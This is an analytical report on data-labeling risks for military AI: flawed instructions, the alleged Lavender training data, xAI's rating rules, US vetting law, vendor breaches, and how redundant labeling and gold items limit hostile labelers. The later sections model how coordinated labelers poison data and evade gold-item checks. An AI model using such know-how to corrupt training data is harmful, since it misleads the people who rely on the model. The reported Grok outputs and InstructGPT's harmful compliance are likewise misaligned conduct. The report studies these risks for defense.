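Instructions can influence labelers more than their writers intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets used to test language understanding. Crowd workers had written the items after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73 percent of the examples for a dataset shared a word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 60 percent of what the workers wrote. For questions about the duration of events, every example used "how long", and so did 88 percent of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask. In a comparison using two of the datasets, the pattern was much rarer when the instructions had no examples.

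Still, about 40 percent of the items didn't have the pattern. Labelers would probably follow an explicit rule more closely than a pattern nobody told them to copy, but they also use their own judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labelers ranked answers for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. All 19 labelers who answered a survey said the instructions made their task clear, yet the labelers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

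This independence can protect a model from bad instructions. When Parmar's team trained smaller models only on items with the pattern, the models scored about 25 percent lower on items without it. The gap shrank to 7 percent when the training data also included items without the pattern, which came from workers who had ignored the examples. Some of the improvement may have come from having more data.

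### Checks that share the mistake

Most quality checks would miss the error about farm crews. Whoever prepares the gold items applies the same rule, so the "correct" answer for a farm crew is "military", and a labeler who recognizes the crew as farmers and labels it that way is marked wrong. Reviewers work from the same instructions. A test set won't reveal the error either if its labelers also followed those instructions. In the datasets that Parmar and colleagues studied, the patterns were about as common in the test data as in the training data.

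Hiring can have the same effect. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75 percent. This is a sensible way to find careful people, but it also screens out people who disagree with whoever wrote the instructions.

An error in the labeling instructions affects most of the items it applies to and passes every check based on the same instructions. Catching it requires a standard from another source, such as reports from people on the ground about who was in the labeled pickup trucks.

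### "Hamas operative" in Lavender's training data

The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

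A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. The team also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. The source's main concern was that training on these workers' communication habits made the system more likely to select civilians with similar habits.

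Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a training method that would make such a mistake especially harmful. The organization analyzed a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a tool it believes is either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The tool used positive unlabeled learning, in which the training data marks some people as militants and leaves everyone else unlabeled. Since nobody is marked as a civilian, no labels contradict a wrong entry.

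Suppose a population includes 25,000 militants and 2,000 civil defense workers, and the training list names 500 of the militants and 40 of the civil defense workers. The list then includes 2 percent of each group, so it gives a model no basis for scoring one group lower than the other, even if the model can tell them apart by their phone use. The 40 wrong entries are only 7 percent of the list, but they lead the model to score all 2,000 civil defense workers like militants.

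According to +972 Magazine, the army approved the system for general use after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found it 90 percent accurate at identifying "affiliation with Hamas". But a person can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, and the magazine describes the 90 percent figure in both ways. If the staff checked only for affiliation, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct result.

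The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a response to The Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. That check would use a standard that doesn't come from the training data, so it could catch a civil defense worker whom the system had wrongly selected. Sources told +972 Magazine that in practice officers spent about 20 seconds on each supposed junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

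The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". However, the claim about civil defense workers in the training data comes from one anonymous source. A senior officer described a similar effect when the army used a broader definition of "Hamas operative" during the war, though the officer seems to have meant the score a person needed to become a target. It is unclear who chose the definition used in training, or whether anyone wrote it down. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

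### Political instructions for xAI's tutors

xAI's instructions to its tutors, the raters it employed to train Grok, are much better documented. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, from February 2025, draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to read a document with ten principles for rating Grok's answers, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge".

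Few people would object to those principles, but the sample answers show what xAI meant by them. In one, a user asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalized groups may be different. xAI graded this "a violation of our principles" because the addition undermined what should have been "a hard yes". Two tutors might disagree about whether Grok's answer was unbiased, but after reading the example both would know how to rate it. If tutors copy examples as readily as Parmar's crowd workers did, the sample answers probably influenced Grok more than the principles did.

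The document also listed "woke ideology" as something tutors should watch for. A later project on "political neutrality" was meant to make Grok more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. Four workers thought the training strongly favored right-wing beliefs, and one said the process seemed designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. Such a filter would have removed the people most likely to object. Another worker called it "very normal work".

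xAI did not respond to Business Insider. Its owner, Elon Musk, has said he wants a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and the company has said Grok will answer "spicy" questions that most other systems reject. The document called wokeness "a breeding ground for bias", so its authors apparently believed they were removing bias. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta train their chatbots on polarizing issues, but that similar instructions from other large companies would be surprising.

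Five months after that report, xAI was one of the four developers to reach agreements with the Pentagon. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* announced a further agreement in December 2025, and Grok joined the portal the following August, with Starshield AI as the supplier. Grok is cleared for Impact Level 5, which Vincent says covers systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. Officials can check how a system protects its data without reading the tutors' instructions.

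There is no public evidence that the February 2025 document influenced the version of Grok that the military uses, and xAI may have rewritten the document since. But the case shows that a developer can build political judgments into a rating scheme, and that the public may learn of them only through a leak.

### Whose preferences did InstructGPT learn?

OpenAI was more open about its instructions in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a site for freelancers. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers to roughly 33,000 requests. Usually only one contractor ranked the answers to each request. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American.

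The researchers devoted part of their paper to the question "Who are we aligning to?" Their answer included the labelers and the customers who sent the requests. They also counted themselves, because they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room.

Replacing some of the contractors who did the labeling would probably have changed little. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices 72.4 percent of the time and the other labelers' choices 69.6 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that the instructions made the labelers alike, since people may share many preferences anyway. The team didn't compare different instructions and said the subject needed more study.

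Labeling instructions seem to have affected OpenAI's InstructGPT noticeably. The researchers asked labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. xAI, by contrast, asked its tutors to "minimize equivocation". OpenAI and xAI both now supply models to the Pentagon, and a similar line in either company's current instructions could affect whether a model mentions doubts about a source in an intelligence summary.

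The other instruction was to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data. The resulting model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When the researchers asked for toxic text and measured its toxicity with separate software, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than that of GPT-3, the model they started from.

For the final evaluation, the researchers instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When the officer asked for the name of a house to strike, the same rater could therefore have chosen the answer that names one under the training instructions and the cautious answer under the evaluation instructions.

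### Who affects the most labels

Suppose a contractor delivers one million labels. Of these, 50,000 are for pickups, and 2,000 of those pickups have people in the back. Reviewers check the images in tiles of 50 objects. A single decision would affect very different numbers of labels depending on who made it.

| Person | Decision | Labels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Name one object | 1 |
| Adjudicator | Settle one disagreement | 1 |
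| Reviewer | Pass or reject one tile | 50 |
| Quality lead | Set the gold answer for pickups carrying people | Up to 2,000, indirectly |
| Instruction author | Write the rule for pickups carrying people | Up to 2,000, or 50,000 for a rule about all pickups |
| Accepting official | Accept or reject the delivery | 1,000,000 |

In a small team, one person may hold several of these jobs. An adjudicator's ruling on one label can affect other labels if people treat it as a precedent. The quality lead influences other labels indirectly, because the gold answer changes them only if labelers learn from failing the test.

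The official's decision affects the most labels, but the official can only accept or refuse the delivery. A careless official could let a bad dataset through but couldn't choose which trucks are labeled military. Whoever writes the instructions can choose both which objects are mislabeled and the direction of the error. If 100 labelers shared the work at random, a hostile one would see only about 20 of the 2,000 pickups.

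**An unreviewed person would therefore have the most influence by writing the instructions.** The same applies to anyone who answers labelers' questions, since a reply can change a rule without changing the document. OpenAI's researchers revised InstructGPT's labeling instructions during the project, so a review only at the start would have missed the later versions.

### Instructions are easier to review than labels

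The instruction writer's work is also the easiest to check. A careful reader can get through ten pages of instructions in under an hour. Checking a million labels at two seconds each, roughly the pace of the students who labeled storm damage, would take about 556 hours. An agency with only one expert available should probably have that person read the instructions first, and could require a second signature for every change.

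This is a good reply, but it assumes that someone reads the instructions and can predict what a rule will do. Events at xAI in 2025 cast doubt on both assumptions. They involved system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Like labeling instructions, system prompts are short and have wide effects.

In February 2025, Grok began blocking results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an unapproved change by one employee, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). After another "unauthorized" change, Grok posted unprompted comments about "white genocide", and the company promised to publish its system prompts, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

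Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) concluded that Grok's training, including its instructions, and the material it drew on had likely both contributed. The new line was short and public, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for a harmless defense of free speech.

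Labeling instructions can be just as misleading. "Mark Hamas operatives" leaves the labeler to decide whether a civil defense worker counts, even though the instruction looks clear. A reviewer would learn more by applying the instructions to a few dozen borderline cases and examining the results, preferably with someone who knows the area. In the pickup example, a local farmer could probably spot the problem in minutes.

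## What vetting do labelers and their employers get?

In the United States, the vetting a labeler gets depends on how secret the data is, and hardly at all on how much the labeler could change a model. People who label classified images need security clearances. Companies with sensitive but unclassified images must follow cybersecurity rules, which require little vetting of individual workers. People who rate answers for a commercial chatbot get whatever checks the vendor chooses, even if the military later uses the chatbot.

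### Classified data

A company can't receive classified data without a facility clearance, a government decision that it is eligible to have such data. Officials consider, among other things, whether a foreign owner could control or influence the company. Employees who will see the data also need personnel clearances, which require a background investigation.

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), 32 CFR Part 117, sets the rules for contractors. Vetting continues after a person gets a clearance. For example, cleared employees must report foreign travel and foreign contacts, and government security agencies analyze the reports for signs of a threat.

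eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the company itself to appoint a senior manager who is accountable for security, a facility security officer, and an official who runs an insider-threat program. In a small company, one person may hold more than one of these jobs. The insider-threat program must "gather, integrate, and report" information that could point to a harmful insider, and investigators can ask for relevant security, cybersecurity and personnel records.

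Government reviewers visit repeatedly, sometimes without notice, and the company must inspect itself at least once a year. The self-inspection must include samples of employees' "derivative classification actions", which are decisions about how secret to mark a document that reuses classified information. These procedures don't require anyone to check the accuracy of employees' data labels, such as whether they correctly labeled the trucks in a convoy "military".

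### Controlled unclassified data

Some government information, such as technical drawings of military equipment, isn't classified but still needs protection. The government calls it controlled unclassified information (CUI). Whether unclassified drone footage is CUI depends on how officials mark it, and contractors have complained that the marking is inconsistent.

A clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires every contractor and subcontractor with such data to protect it. In practice, they must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a cybersecurity standard that covers areas such as passwords, encryption and incident response. Only two requirements are listed under personnel security. They require the company to screen people before giving them access and to protect the data when they leave or change jobs. The standard doesn't specify what the screening must involve.

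For years, contractors largely vouched for themselves. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC) was supposed to change that. Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026) describes its three levels. Level 1 requires 15 basic security controls, Level 2 requires the 110 in the NIST standard, and Level 3 adds another 24. The Pentagon planned to introduce the checks in four phases, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

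| Phase | Planned start | New requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 for some contracts | Suspended |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Uncertain |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | One of the three levels for all contracts | Uncertain |

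The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to begin, and started a 60-day review (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). By September it had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half of the respondents supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In late October, the task force in charge outlined short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). There has been no sign since then that Phase 2 has restarted.

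For now, a labeling company that holds controlled unclassified information mostly assesses its own security, though the government still does some checks. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, warns that a company's self-assessment score could become evidence against it under the False Claims Act, which imposes financial penalties for fraud against the government.

### Commercial data

None of these rules applies to a rater who compares two chatbot answers about a recipe. The rater sees no classified or controlled information, so the developer and its vendors can decide whom to accept.

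Vendors screen people mainly to find out who can do the work. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Krystal Kauffman, a former worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, recalls that platforms asked about everything from her smart devices to her taste in music and used the answers to assign tasks. She doesn't mention any question about security in *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026). A vendor could run background checks if a customer paid for them, and some may.

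As a result, a freelancer whose example answers help determine what GenAI.mil's models refuse may need only an email address and a passing test score, while a clerk who files classified photographs but never labels them needs a clearance.

### The power to leak and the power to alter

**US rules base vetting on what people can read, not what they can change.** When the Department of Defense (2020) put the contractor rules into regulation, it said their purpose was to prevent "unauthorized disclosure". NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of controlled information. A wrong label discloses nothing, so it falls outside both purposes.

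Suppose a cleared quality lead gets 1,000 civilian pickups in one valley labeled as military vehicles. The lead takes no documents home, meets no foreigners and uses the labeling software as intended. The lead's travel and contact reports would contain nothing unusual. An insider-threat program that looked for large downloads or logins at strange hours would find none, and a government reviewer would find the images properly secured.

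The NIST standard might help an investigator find out later who changed the labels, because it requires companies to keep records that trace actions on their systems to individual users. But someone would first have to notice the false alarms in the valley and suspect the training data.

Clearances probably do reduce the number of malicious labelers, and they make it much harder to work under a false name. The government's guidelines for granting them also cover support for sabotage and unauthorized changes to data. Someone who owes money to a foreign intelligence service is a risk in a labeling job as well as in a job that involves keeping secrets. But clearances do little about careless labelers or honest ones following a bad instruction, who are likely to be far more common than malicious ones.

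Part 117 comes closest to addressing the power to alter in its rules for a company's owners and senior officials. The government can let one of them go without a clearance if the company formally declares that the person will not see classified information and is not in a position to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" on classified contracts. The second condition concerns influence rather than access. The same rule covers officials with "direct or indirect authority" over issues affecting classified work, which might include a manager who writes labeling instructions. Even then, the manager would only need a clearance, and nobody would have to read the instructions.

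The government also designates a position "sensitive" if the holder could seriously harm national security, whether or not the holder sees anything classified. An agency could in principle apply this designation to the people who write labeling instructions and settle labelers' disagreements for a targeting model. It would still have to work out how to apply it to a commercial vendor, whose staff may not know that the military will later use the chatbot they are working on.

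### What Congress has asked for

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law that Congress enacted in December 2025, addresses the power to alter AI systems much more directly than any of the clearance rules. Section 1512 ordered the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for AI within 180 days, or by June 16, 2026. The policy must cover model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and must set standards for testing and auditing that protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation" (US Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

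US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to have a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The section addresses insider threats and data poisoning separately. The insider clause covers risks to and from "the workforce of the Department of Defense", which wouldn't normally include a contractor's labelers. Data poisoning is listed under supply-chain risks, alongside counterfeit parts. A hostile labeler therefore fits the supply-chain clause better, which could lead the Pentagon to vet companies and their data sources more closely than the individuals who produce the data.

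Which companies the section covers depends on its definitions:

- A company that labels images under a contract with NGA, which is part of the Department of Defense, would probably be covered. The section applies to entities that develop AI under an agreement with the department, and its definition of AI technology includes "data used in the development of such system".
- A vendor that sells ratings to OpenAI or Google has no such agreement, so the section doesn't reach it directly.
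- The developers themselves do have agreements with the Pentagon. The framework could therefore require them to vet raters or keep records of who produced their data, but the section doesn't order this.

The Pentagon also has to weigh the benefits of any requirement against the cost of slowing AI development.

As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the policy, the framework or the review of its AI security, though it may have finished some of them privately. Section 1512 required the Pentagon to give Congress the review by August 31, and Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still outstanding three weeks before the deadline. Section 1513 sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect and requires only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains. The law also calls for the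 framework to build on existing programs such as CMMC, whose outside assessments are now suspended.

Section 1532 of the NDAA bars AI systems from certain countries, including China, and the Pentagon has until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The ban doesn't stop an American developer from training its own model on ratings from people in China or anywhere else.

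The act for fiscal 2027 may not close that gap. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The House committee's bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US Congress, 2026), would create pilot programs for automated tools that monitor the security of AI data and for verifying which person authorized a consequential action. It would also prohibit humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries. An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. None of these provisions governs where labelers work or who employs them, and it is unclear whether the final act will.

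### Known failures at vendors

Several companies that handle training data have had security failures. These failures are evidence of how vendors behave, but none shows that anyone changed a military model.

The incident closest to Maven involved its contractor Clarifai. Wired reported in June 2018 that a former employee had sued the company, alleging that someone in Russia had compromised its systems in 2017 and that Clarifai had failed to tell the Pentagon promptly. Clarifai said an untargeted bot had infected a research server without reaching any data or code. The two sides agree that there was an intrusion but disagree about its origin and seriousness. There is no public evidence that the intruder reached Maven's images or labels.

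In June 2025, Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale AI's project documents, including material for Google, Meta and xAI, in online files that anyone with the link could open. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. If those included labeling instructions, the edit access is more worrying than the leak. Business Insider did not show that an outsider had changed anything, and the files concerned commercial projects. Scale disabled public sharing and said it would investigate.

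The same month, Inc. reported that many people without the required qualifications had joined a Scale project for Google that was supposed to use experts, and that some had submitted gibberish or chatbot text. Scale disputed the report. Commercial screening is designed only to find people who can do the work, and if the report was right, it failed to do that here. Scale's defense projects may not have had the same problem, since they may use different staff and checks.

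In 2026, Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and rate training data, confirmed a breach connected to LiteLLM, an open-source tool used by many AI companies. The public concern was about stolen data, but stolen instructions and worker records could also help an adversary who is planning sabotage decide which workers to approach and which errors would pass review.

Labelers' accounts can also pass to other people without any hacking. Business Insider reported in 2025 that people were using Facebook groups to buy and sell accounts for AI training work. The buyers may only want work that the platform doesn't offer in their country, but the vendor no longer knows who is producing the labels, and an audit trail leads to the person who sold the account. US prosecutors have also brought cases over North Koreans who used false identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies.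 None of the publicly known cases involves someone labeling data for a military model.

### Supervisors who couldn't judge the work

The closest parallel to weak vetting of labelers is in the Pentagon's cloud computing. People who handle the department's sensitive data must be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft wanted to use engineers in China and elsewhere to maintain the systems, so it had American "digital escorts" carry out or supervise their work. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. It found that many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, so an escort could enter an engineer's commands without being able to tell whether they were harmful.

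*Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that the system lasted nearly a decade and that top Pentagon officials said they hadn't known about it. ProPublica showed that the supervision was inadequate, but not that any of the engineers had sabotaged a system or stolen data.

Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defense act by barring engineers in China and other adversarial countries from this work. The ban applies even if a US citizen supervises them, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

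The escorts met the nationality requirement, so on paper each sensitive action involved a trusted American. But they often didn't meet NIST's condition for dual authorization, which is that each person must be able to detect incorrect procedures. The same could happen in labeling. If an agency had a cleared officer approve batches of radar images without training in how to read them, the officer's approval would add very little protection.

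### Has a labeler ever sabotaged a military dataset?

There is no known public case of a labeler deliberately corrupting a military dataset.

The nearest well-documented case was at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, the company said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied rumors that the damage involved more than 8,000 processors and tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

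The case shows that even a junior insider at a leading AI company may be willing to sabotage training. But the intern was not a labeler. According to ByteDance, he interfered with the training jobs themselves, using direct access to computing systems that labelers don't have. The project was also civilian, and failed training runs are much easier to notice than a few hundred plausible but wrong labels.

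The lack of cases is weak evidence, though I think most security officers would find it somewhat reassuring, since labelers have worked on Maven for nine years and disgruntled employees are not rare.

A deliberately wrong label looks like an honest mistake, few agencies are likely to investigate one, and a case on a classified program might never become public.

### Should labelers know the work is military?

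Crowd workers on Maven in 2017 didn't know whom they were working for, and many other labelers may not have known either. In February 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation of Appen, an Australian company that says it has a million workers who speak more than 500 languages. The investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), found that Appen had $17 million in contracts with US military agencies between 2005 and 2020.

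The contracts were for language data, such as recordings and transcripts used to train speech recognition software. Three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, worth $287,500 in total, supplied data for a "tactical language interpreter". One of them, worth $145,000, mentioned the Rivet Joint, an Air Force spy plane that intercepts communications. Two other contracts mentioned Somali, one for a database of telephone conversations and transcripts and the other for Air Force research on military uses of speech and audio.

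Appen's managers thought sanctions made it too difficult to pay people in Somalia, so they looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One was Ismail (not his real name), who had left Somalia as a child and lived in the Kakuma refugee camp. Between 2015 and 2018, he transcribed short recordings of news reports, public meetings and people talking in markets. He and his friends wondered what the work was for, and the platform hid even the project manager's name.

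The Bureau established that Appen sold language data to the military and didn't tell its workers about such customers. It couldn't connect Ismail's tasks to a particular defense contract, or establish whether Appen's data ended up in software on the Rivet Joint or whether the Air Force used it to test equipment or train crews. One military unit answered a records request with 720 fully redacted pages, and Appen didn't comment. Ismail, a refugee from Somalia's civil war, may therefore have unknowingly helped the US military listen to other Somalis, but this hasn't been proven.

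Kauffman had a similar experience with images. She had enjoyed marking whales and tortoises for GeoHIVE, a project on Mechanical Turk, until she got a task marking "border crossings", which were footpaths and tire tracks in a desert. Each set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. She stopped after a few sets because she feared that someone would use the labels to catch people. She later learned that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had defense and homeland security contracts. Maxar is now Vantor, one of the partners on NGA's Sequoia contract. Kauffman doesn't know who ordered the border task.

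One argument for telling workers how their labels will be used is that they could then consent or refuse. Ismail didn't get that choice. He might have refused to help an air force that was bombing Somalia, or been glad to help it fight al-Shabaab, the militant group there. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, told the Bureau that workers can discover afterward that they put other people in danger, and then keep blaming themselves.

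Informed workers can also improve security by objecting to a bad instruction, but they need someone to tell. Contractors that do classified work must tell all their personnel about government hotlines for reporting security problems, and these hotlines are meant to protect callers from reprisal. A gig worker who doesn't know the project manager's name has no comparable way to report a problem.

The argument for not telling workers who the customer is is that secrecy protects them from targeted recruitment, and the military from its results. Suppose 200 of a platform's million workers are labeling for a military project. A foreign intelligence service that approached workers at random would need about 5,000 attempts to reach one of them. If the task description named the customer, the service could sign up for the task.

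But this secrecy protects less than it seems to. Kauffman guessed from the pictures alone that her task was sensitive, and she and other workers then traced the company behind it. Short audio clips from a market reveal less than pictures do. Secrecy also gives workers one less reason to report mistakes.

Kauffman proposes letting workers opt out of weapons and surveillance projects when they join a platform, just as they already answer questions about their phones. This is a sensible compromise, because workers who object would be spared the work and those who stay would know only that some of their tasks might be military. A hostile worker could still stay in and look for tasks that look military, so the platform would need to check identities and assign items at random. Secrecy makes little sense for quality leads and the people who write the instructions, because they need to know what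 a model is for to do their jobs well, and there are few enough of them to vet properly.

### What stricter vetting would cost

The simplest response would be to require clearances for everyone who labels data for a military model. That would be expensive for imagery and close to impossible for commercial language models, because developers collected much of those models' data before the Pentagon became a customer.

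A full clearance usually takes months, but labeling needs can change within days. If a new type of drone appears over a battlefield, a company whose recruits are all waiting for clearances can't quickly add people to label it. A detector that misses the drone for three months may do more harm than the saboteur the clearance was meant to keep out.

Strict rules also favor large companies, and the Pentagon gave this as a reason for suspending CMMC's outside assessments. In a July 2026 memo quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors for driving small businesses and new entrants away from defense contracts. Enabled Intelligence was a small company when it won Sequoia. With fewer suppliers, an agency would also find it harder to check one company's labels against another's.

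An agency could limit these costs by vetting people more thoroughly the more influence they have. On a project with 100 labelers, five reviewers and two people who write the instructions, thoroughly checking only the reviewers and instruction writers would take about a fifteenth of the effort of checking all 107 people. Someone would still have to verify the labelers' identities and check their work.

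Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which also narrows the range of people who judge the data. A former manager told the Bureau that his team on Appen's Somali work had to standardize spelling across several dialects, and that the only dictionary they could find was between Italian and Somali. Few Americans with clearances could have done that job. People like Ismail, or the farmer who could recognize a truckload of farm workers in minutes, could not have gotten a clearance.

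## What does it catch to have several people label each item?

Redundant labeling, in which two or more people independently judge the same item, limits the harm that hostile labelers can do if they get past vetting. It catches scattered mistakes well and removes most of a lone saboteur's influence over labels that have a correct answer. It helps much less with preferences on which honest raters disagree, and hardly at all with mistakes that all the labelers share.

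### Three honest labelers

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. Suppose three labelers each decide whether a pickup is military or civilian, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one labeler's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent, so the majority is wrong on 2.8 percent of items.

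A majority vote of three labelers takes less than three times the work of using one. If the first two agree, a third can't change the result, so a company needs a third label only for the 18 percent of items on which they disagree. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a longer version for text, in which two people labeled each sample, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority.

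### A dishonest group

Now suppose that a set contains 100,000 items and that a coordinated group supplies 5 percent of the labels. The example assumes that:

- each item has two possible labels, and honest labelers always choose the right one;
- software assigns items at random from a large pool of labelers, so each label has a 5 percent chance of coming from the group, whoever supplied the others;
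- group members always choose the same wrong label, without needing to see each other's answers;
- if the rule is unanimity and the three labels differ, an honest adjudicator settles the item correctly.

With one label per item, the group controls 5,000 items. To win a majority of three, it needs at least two labels. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%, which comes to 725 items. Under unanimity it needs all three labels, which it gets on about 12 items. In the valley with 1,250 pickups, the group would control the final label on about 62 pickups with single labeling, about nine with a majority of three, and most likely none with unanimity.

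Honest labelers make mistakes, which helps the group because one member and one mistaken honest labeler also form a majority. The last column of the table shows how many more labels would be wrong if honest labelers made mistakes 10 percent of the time and the group lied about every item.

| Rule | Items the group controls alone | Extra wrong labels with 10 percent honest error |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 5,000 | 4,500 |
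| Majority of three | 725 | about 2,900 |
| Unanimity of three | about 12 | about 205 |

Requiring all labelers to agree creates a lot of work for adjudicators. Three honest labelers, each with a 10 percent error rate, disagree on 27 percent of items, so adjudicators would have to settle 27,000 out of 100,000 even if nobody was dishonest. If the group lied about everything, that number would rise to about 37,000. A manager would probably notice that increase, but not the effect of a few hundred lies.

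A single dishonest labeler can't outvote two accurate colleagues, as long as the software never gives the same person the same item twice. A saboteur therefore has to recruit others or obtain more accounts. People buy and sell labeling accounts online, so the protection depends on the vendor knowing who is using each account.

### When honest raters disagree

Labelers often disagree when there is no correct answer. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and a second group, which Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 percent.

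Suppose any two honest raters agree on 73 percent of comparisons on average, and each comparison offers two answers. Assignment is still random, and the group still supplies 5 percent of the ratings and votes together. When an item has two honest raters and one group member, the honest raters split 27 percent of the time, and the group member then decides the result. This happens on 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² × 0.27 of the 100,000 items, or about 3,655. The group also decides the 725 items where it has at least two members, which brings its total to about 4,380 items, or 4.4 percent, compared with 5 percent if each item had one rater.

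The average does not show what happens in the cases that matter most for dispositions. Suppose honest raters are evenly divided on whether a report should include a caveat nobody asked for. The group then decides the outcome of 7.5 percent of such comparisons with three raters, which is more than with one. Majority voting also enlarges a small lead, whether it comes from honest raters or from the group. If the group always opposes the caveat, a single rating goes against the caveat 52.5 percent of the time, a majority of three 53.7 percent, and a majority of 101 about 69 percent.

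A developer can avoid this amplification by training the reward model on every rating instead of the majority's choice. The group would then have only its 5 percent of the votes. Requiring unanimity would be impractical, because at this level of agreement three honest raters would disagree on about 40 percent of comparisons. An adjudicator would then decide nearly all the contested questions.

### Gold items

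Gold items, whose correct answers the manager already knows, test labelers without comparing them with each other. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes an image-labeling project that hid gold items in the work of 1,436 people, limited how much each person could do in a day and blocked answers that came too fast. The labelers made 438,667 judgments of 104,450 images, about four per image. Even so, about 9 percent of the images got no accepted label.

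These tests are good at finding people who guess. Suppose a labeler handles 1,000 items, 50 of them gold. Someone choosing at random between two labels would get about 25 of the 50 wrong, while an honest labeler with a 10 percent error rate would get about five wrong. But a labeler who deliberately mislabeled 20 chosen items would, on average, mislabel only one gold item, and one extra mistake wouldn't stand out from five honest ones.

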